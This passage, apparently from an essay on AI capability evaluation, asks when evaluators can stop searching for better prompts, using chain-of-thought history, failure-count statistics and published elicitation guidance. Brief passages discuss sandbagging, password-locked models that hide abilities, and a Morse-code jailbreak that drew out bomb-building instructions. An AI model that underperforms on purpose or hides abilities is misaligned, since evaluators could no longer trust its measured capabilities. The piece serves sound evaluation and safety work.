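The other reading is that the surprises continue but now come from parts of the set-up that a prompt doesn't change. The ARC-AGI-3 results are the strongest evidence for this. Some evidence also suggests that reasoning models don't always perform at their best by default. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) used a prompt that made such models skip their long reasoning. As the number of attempts per problem grew, they solved about as many problems as they did with long reasoning, or more, using far fewer tokens. In the AIME experiment by Zhang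 and colleagues, the mixture of base and trained models solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. Reinforcement learning had improved single answers but made some correct answers harder to reach.

A gap as wide as Astra's may be uncommon, though. ARC-AGI-3 games run for hundreds of moves, and a harness that loses earlier information does more damage with every move. When a model reads a word problem once and answers it in one reply, the harness has much less information to lose.

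## What the record implies for stopping after failed attempts

### Patience rules on the 2022 scores

Suppose an evaluator who has not heard of chain-of-thought prompting tests text-davinci-002 on MultiArith and stops as soon as a new prompt adds less than one percentage point. With no exemplars, the model scores 17.7%. Two standard exemplars raise the score to 33.7% and eight raise it to 33.8%, so she stops and reports about 34%. If the same eight exemplars had included the reasoning steps, the model would have scored 93.0%.

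Waiting for a few more failures would not have helped if she had kept to standard exemplars, since 16 are not much better than eight. She might also reasonably have tried shuffling them. Wei and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which changing the order of the exemplars moved GPT-3's score on a classification test from 54.3% to 93.4%. But when they shuffled the exemplars for LaMDA, it usually made little difference.

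A researcher could also have changed the idea behind the prompt and still failed. Wei and colleagues tested three other kinds of exemplars on GSM8K with LaMDA and PaLM. One kind gave only an equation before the answer, another replaced the equation with a row of dots of the same length, and the third put the reasoning after the answer. The dots and the late reasoning scored about the same as standard prompting, and the equations did not help much. Wei and colleagues already had the successful prompt and ran these tests to find out why written steps worked. All three variations were sensible ideas, and someone without that prompt could have tried them and concluded that changing the exemplars would not raise scores.

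Kojima and colleagues' 16 openings for an answer are kinder to the rule. Nine of them raise the score far above the 17.7% baseline, and the other seven score 18.8% or less. Say the evaluator tries them in random order without repeating any, and counts only gains of at least two points. (With a threshold of one point, "Don't think. Just feel." would count as progress.) The chance that the first k openings are all useless is the product of the first k terms of

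7/16 × 6/15 × 5/14 × 4/13 × …

| Failures before she stops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping without a useful opening | 44% | 17.5% | 6% | 2% |

Stopping after three failed attempts looks fairly safe on these numbers. In about 89% of random orders, she would finish with an opening that scores above 70%.

These odds make the rule look better than it is because the researchers already knew what to look for. Kojima and colleagues chose nine of the openings to encourage written reasoning after finding that it worked. They ran the other seven for comparison in August 2022, at least two months later. If they had added 70 useless openings instead of seven, stopping after three failures would have meant giving up before reaching a good one 69% of the time, with the same model and the same nine good openings.

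When to stop depends on the share of working prompts among those an evaluator would think of herself, which nobody has measured. If the share is 2%, the chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. She would need 149 attempts (ln 0.05 / ln 0.98, rounded up) for a 95% chance of at least one success.

### What a run of failures can rule out

The same arithmetic gives a limit on how common the missed prompts can be. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. At 95% confidence, the evaluator can rule out any p that makes this less than 5%. The largest p she can't rule out is the solution of (1 − p)ᵏ = 0.05, which is

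p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is about −3.

| Failures in a row | Exact limit on p | 3/k |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 149 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Five failures in a row are compatible with almost half of all similar attempts succeeding. Twenty failures provide little evidence about whether one prompt in 50 would work. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks it equally likely that 2% of her prompts would work and that none would. After 20 failures, Bayes' rule still gives a 40% chance that 2% would work. It takes 146 failures to bring that chance below 5%.

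The bound covers how often an attempt would succeed, but not how much a success would add. On MultiArith, each of the nine useful openings raised the score by between 28 and 61 points. A 2% chance of gaining 60 points is an expected gain of 1.2 points, which is more than the one-point threshold at which the evaluator in the example gave up. For a dangerous ability, the average may matter less than the single prompt that works, because whoever finds that prompt can reuse and share it.

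People outside the evaluation can also make many more attempts. If one prompt in 10,000 works, an evaluator who tries 149 will find nothing 98.5% of the time. If 10,000 users then try one prompt each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to learn more from such tests than a count of successes. For each query, the researchers estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled output shows the target behaviour. Many queries have a probability that is below 1% but not zero, and much of the risk after release comes from the few with the highest. The researchers therefore study how the top of the distribution grows with the number of queries. The 99th percentile is roughly the highest probability to expect among 100 queries, and the 99.99th is roughly the highest among 10,000.

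That improves on the 3/k bound when users will send queries like those in the test. It doesn't solve the problem seen in 2022, because measurements with standard exemplars would probably have given little idea of how much written steps could raise scores.

Software can also keep an evaluation running longer when scores are very low. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a package that ends an evaluation early once the estimated score is precise and stable enough. If the estimate is below 1%, the package by default multiplies the width of its uncertainty range by five before checking whether to stop, which gives rare successes more time to appear. This would have been useful on Kojima and colleagues' last-letters task, where direct answers scored 0.2%. But text-davinci-002's direct score on MultiArith was 17.7%, far above the 1% threshold, even though that score missed most of what the model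 could do.

### Twenty attempts at one idea

The 3/k bound also assumes that attempts are independent, but rewordings of one prompt will mostly fail together if the underlying idea is wrong. An evaluator might fail 20 times with five ideas, each worded four ways. In the extreme case where all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, these are only five independent attempts, and the limit on p rises from 14% to 45%. If all 20 attempts reword a single idea, the limit is 95%, which rules out almost nothing.

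Automatic searches can drift toward similar prompts without anyone intending it. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), a program that improved five-section prompts changed an average of 4.3 sections in the first round but only 1.3 in the second and third. Later prompts were therefore very similar to earlier ones, just when a patience rule would be counting failures.

Evaluators could count failed attempts by kind of method and stop only when several kinds have failed. The evaluator who used the standard exemplars would then have recorded one failed idea and tried another. But someone has to list the kinds in advance, and the list can't include a method that nobody has thought of. Before 2022, a reasonable list might have had a single entry for few-shot prompting, which would have covered chain-of-thought exemplars too. A list drawn up today would include written steps and might include the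 surrounding software, which made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

The right kind of prompt does not always work. In Wei and colleagues' list-reversal task, all three co-authors knew to write out the steps, but only one produced a prompt that worked. If the team had accepted the other two results, it would have concluded that the model could not reverse lists even with written steps.

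The anecdote is two sentences in an appendix, with no count of the prompts each person tried, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. A better-documented case on the coin-flip task supports the same conclusion. With standard prompting, the model scored 50.0%, no better than guessing. It scored 71.4% with steps written by one co-author and 99.6% with steps written by another. Arithmetic scores depended less on who wrote the steps, and everyone's exemplars beat standard prompting by a wide margin.

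An evaluator can reduce the risk of stopping too early by asking several people to write prompts separately, before they see one another's failed attempts. Otherwise, they may all start from the same idea. Using several people takes more staff time than asking one person to continue, and colleagues who read the same papers will still tend to think alike. Useful prompts can also come from outside such a group, as when players of a text adventure game were among the first to get GPT-3 to work in steps.

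Very different prompts can also reveal failures that careful testers miss. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after the system's release. This case is more about whether a model will answer than whether it can, but testers could not have found the failure by rewording requests in plain English.

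### Fine-tuning as a check

Fine-tuning depends less than prompting on finding the right words, because it changes the model's parameters to suit the task. If a little training raises the score sharply, the prompts were probably leaving some ability unused. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried several ways to recover the ability without the password. Fine-tuning worked best.

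GSM8K scores suggest how this check might have worked in 2022. With standard exemplars, text-davinci-002 levelled off at 15.6%. Kojima and colleagues list a score of 33% for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on the GSM8K training problems. An evaluator who saw both figures would have had good reason to doubt that 15.6% was the limit. The comparison is imperfect because the fine-tuned model was an earlier GPT-3. Even 33% was not the limit, since text-davinci-002 reached 48.7% without fine-tuning when the exemplars included written steps.

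The result also depends on what the evaluator trains the model to write. Cobbe and colleagues' smaller model scored about four times as high after training on full solutions as after training on final answers alone. An evaluator who thought final answers were enough would probably have fine-tuned on those and seen a second low score that seemed to confirm the first. Full solutions are also expensive, and there may be few experts who can write them for a dangerous skill.

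Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* raises the further problem that advanced models may do best with strategies people would not use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents called the scoring program about eight times as often as humans did. Training such a model to imitate human solutions could lower its score. Reinforcement learning avoids imitation, but it can reward a good strategy only if the model finds one during training.

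A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Redwood Research suspects that simple sandbagging would often be easy to train away, but harder if a model did it only on a few important tasks missing from the training set. In 2022, models failed with standard prompts and did better when the prompts changed, which can be explained without sandbagging.

### A margin for prompts that come later

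Evaluators can also add a margin to the measured score, on the assumption that someone will do better than they did. Choosing the size of that margin is difficult. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, offers one possible basis. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to 20 times more training compute would.

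A margin in training compute fails when scores plateau with scale, which is when it is most needed. Between PaLM's two larger sizes, the direct-answer score on GSM8K rose by almost nine points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a 20-fold margin would add less than 12 points to the largest model's 17.9%, bringing it to about 29%, whereas prompting the same model to write out its steps raised its score to 56.5%. LaMDA's curve was flatter, so the same margin would have added about two points to its 6.5%, while written steps raised it to 17.1%.

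A margin in percentage points would avoid this, but the evaluator would have to choose its size. The margin would have to be 59 points to cover the jump that text-davinci-002 made on MultiArith when its exemplars included reasoning steps. Almost any model that scored above 40% on a test of a dangerous ability would then count as fully capable, so the test would do little to distinguish between models.

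Testing a model again after release reduces reliance on a guess made beforehand. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists outsiders' discovery of new elicitation methods as a reason to re-test a model. *The Elicitation Game* reports numerous cases in which people drew out hidden abilities, sometimes long after a model's release.

Re-testing only reduces harm if the developer can still act on the result. Redwood Research makes this a condition of its argument. While the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat evaluations as methods improve and respond if the model becomes more dangerous. Nobody can withdraw a model once its parameters are on thousands of computers, so the evaluator needs a larger safety margin before release. Re-testing also depends on somebody noticing the new method, and the first reports of step-by-step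 reasoning in GPT-3 were in forum posts and tweets.

### Published guidance on when to stop

Current guidance for evaluators covers how to search in much more detail than when to stop. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a joint document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and the European Union. It calls for evaluators to record every setting they tried, including the ones they discarded, and to note what they changed and why. A reader could then see whether 20 failed attempts tested 20 different ideas or only one.

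The network also recommends splitting the test questions. The evaluator explores with two to five of them, uses 70–80% to improve the prompts, and keeps the last 20–30% for the reported score. This guards against a score inflated by luck in choosing the best of many prompts, but makes small gains harder to confirm. For MultiArith's 600 problems, the reserved set would have 120 to 180 questions, so one percentage point would be only one or two answers. The jump from 34% to 93% would still be unmistakable. The document gives no number of failures after which to stop searching, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation are good practice.

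Researchers at the AI Security Institute start with a baseline and a pilot study, and report both positive and negative results. Their checklist includes exhausting the prompting techniques that could raise the score, such as chain-of-thought reasoning. An evaluator who followed it would not repeat the earlier mistake of benchmarking models only on bare answers. But a team can exhaust only the techniques it knows about, and the institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft".

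METR comes closest to a stopping rule, which it bases on the model's failures rather than the number of prompts tried. Its evaluators read what the model did and decide what caused each failure. They treat a failure as spurious if a small, general fix would remove it, for example when a bug cuts off the instructions or the model refuses the task. They fix such failures or count the attempts as successes. When failures look like real limits, they make an honest effort to fix them on a set of practice tasks and accept the failures that remain. They can stop when they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important types if fixing those only leads to new ones.

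This method is better than counting low scores, because a model that makes a different sort of mistake after each fix seems less likely to have reached its limit. It also depends heavily on judgement. METR acknowledges in its *autonomy evals guide* that the method may overestimate a model's abilities if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious. In 2021, evaluators could easily have made the opposite mistake, because a wrong answer to a word problem looked like a real limit. METR now expects evaluators to let the model reason in writing, which accounts for the 2022 discovery of chain-of-thought prompting but not for methods yet to be discovered.

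Redwood Research and Google DeepMind approach the question by asking who might misuse the model. In the part of the task that Redwood Research calls human-bounding elicitation, a team of testers stands in for the people who might attack or misuse the system. The testers have done enough if they are more capable than those people. For example, 100 full-time contractors outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and are probably more skilled. The contractors could not outdo everyone who works on open models, but they can read the same published methods as the terrorists.

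On this view, 20 failures by a strong team are stronger evidence than 20 failures by one tired evaluator. But the team's failures are much less reassuring when someone outside it makes the useful discovery and the discovery spreads quickly. Once "Let's think step by step" was published, using it took no skill. An attacker with little ability could have started using it the same day, after the evaluation had ended.

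Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that there is no clear point at which to stop, because a score can always be improved somehow. It discusses stopping once the developer has put in more quality-weighted effort than an attacker would, but describes this as probably too cautious and a poor use of resources. It also warns that a later technique may show that a company released a model without adequate safeguards. It leaves the developer to weigh this risk against that of being too cautious.

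Developers do not always explain how they strike this balance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on whether they justify their elicitation as equal to what attackers would attempt. It gave 50% to one framework, whose developer promised to use prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools to avoid underestimating its models but gave no evidence that this would match an attacker's efforts. The US standards agency NIST was still collecting comments on its draft guidance in March 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

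### The case for stopping anyway

Patience rules are still reasonable, because an evaluator has to stop at some point and most long searches do end in small gains. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, the second and third rounds of new prompts on a legal classification task added an average of only 0.2 or 0.3 correct answers per round, depending on how much feedback the program received. With the fuller feedback, about three answers switched between right and wrong in each round, so the new prompts broke nearly as many answers as they fixed.

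*Prompt Smart, Pay Less* (2025) likewise reports diminishing or even negative returns from trying more prompts in each round. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), methods that had a model study its errors and rewrite the prompt made most of their gains in the first two or three steps. After that, the prompts filled with details of particular examples and became less general. The paper's own method, GRACE, kept improving steadily and reached the highest final score. The older methods therefore plateaued because of how they searched, while the model could still do better.

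These studies mostly support stopping one kind of search, in which a program edits the instructions for a known task. The programs did not look for something as different as written steps had been in 2021. The studies also provide little evidence about rare large gains, because a handful of short searches would usually miss a jump that occurs once in 50 or 100 attempts.

Stopping early can also be reasonable. Writing out reasoning steps barely helped the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MultiArith, so an evaluator who gave up on that model after a few failures would have saved time and missed very little.

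Cost is the strongest practical argument for stopping. Running 149 prompts on all of MultiArith takes 89,400 answers, which is manageable if each is a few sentences long. But GPT-6 Astra's best result on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $19,000 for one run, and 149 runs at that price would cost roughly $2.8 million. Money spent on the 100th prompt for one ability also can't be spent on a first test of another. Even with enough money, evaluators may be limited by the time that developers allow. In the time it had with OpenAI's o1 models, METR could not confidently set an upper limit on their abilities, partly because small changes to the surrounding software still produced substantial gains.

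Setting a stopping rule in advance also helps prevent an evaluator from stopping when the score suits her employer or continuing until it suits her own expectations. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers preregistration, in which researchers agree on their methods before collecting data, best practice. A patience rule is easier to preregister than a plan to continue "until we feel sure".

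A sensible compromise is for the evaluator to abandon a kind of prompt after three or four variations that change nothing, and put the remaining effort into another kind or have another person try. Wei and colleagues' intuition was that writing out the reasoning helps most when the task is hard and takes several steps, the model is large, and scores have risen little with model size. That intuition comes from a single technique, but it suggests that a plateau in scores on a hard task as models grow is a reason to try a different kind of prompt before giving up.

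How an evaluator words the result also matters. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one testing configuration unless it includes an account of how the testers tried to elicit the ability. The evaluator who stopped at eight exemplars could truthfully have reported that text-davinci-002's best MultiArith score was 33.8% across three prompts, all of which asked for the answer directly.
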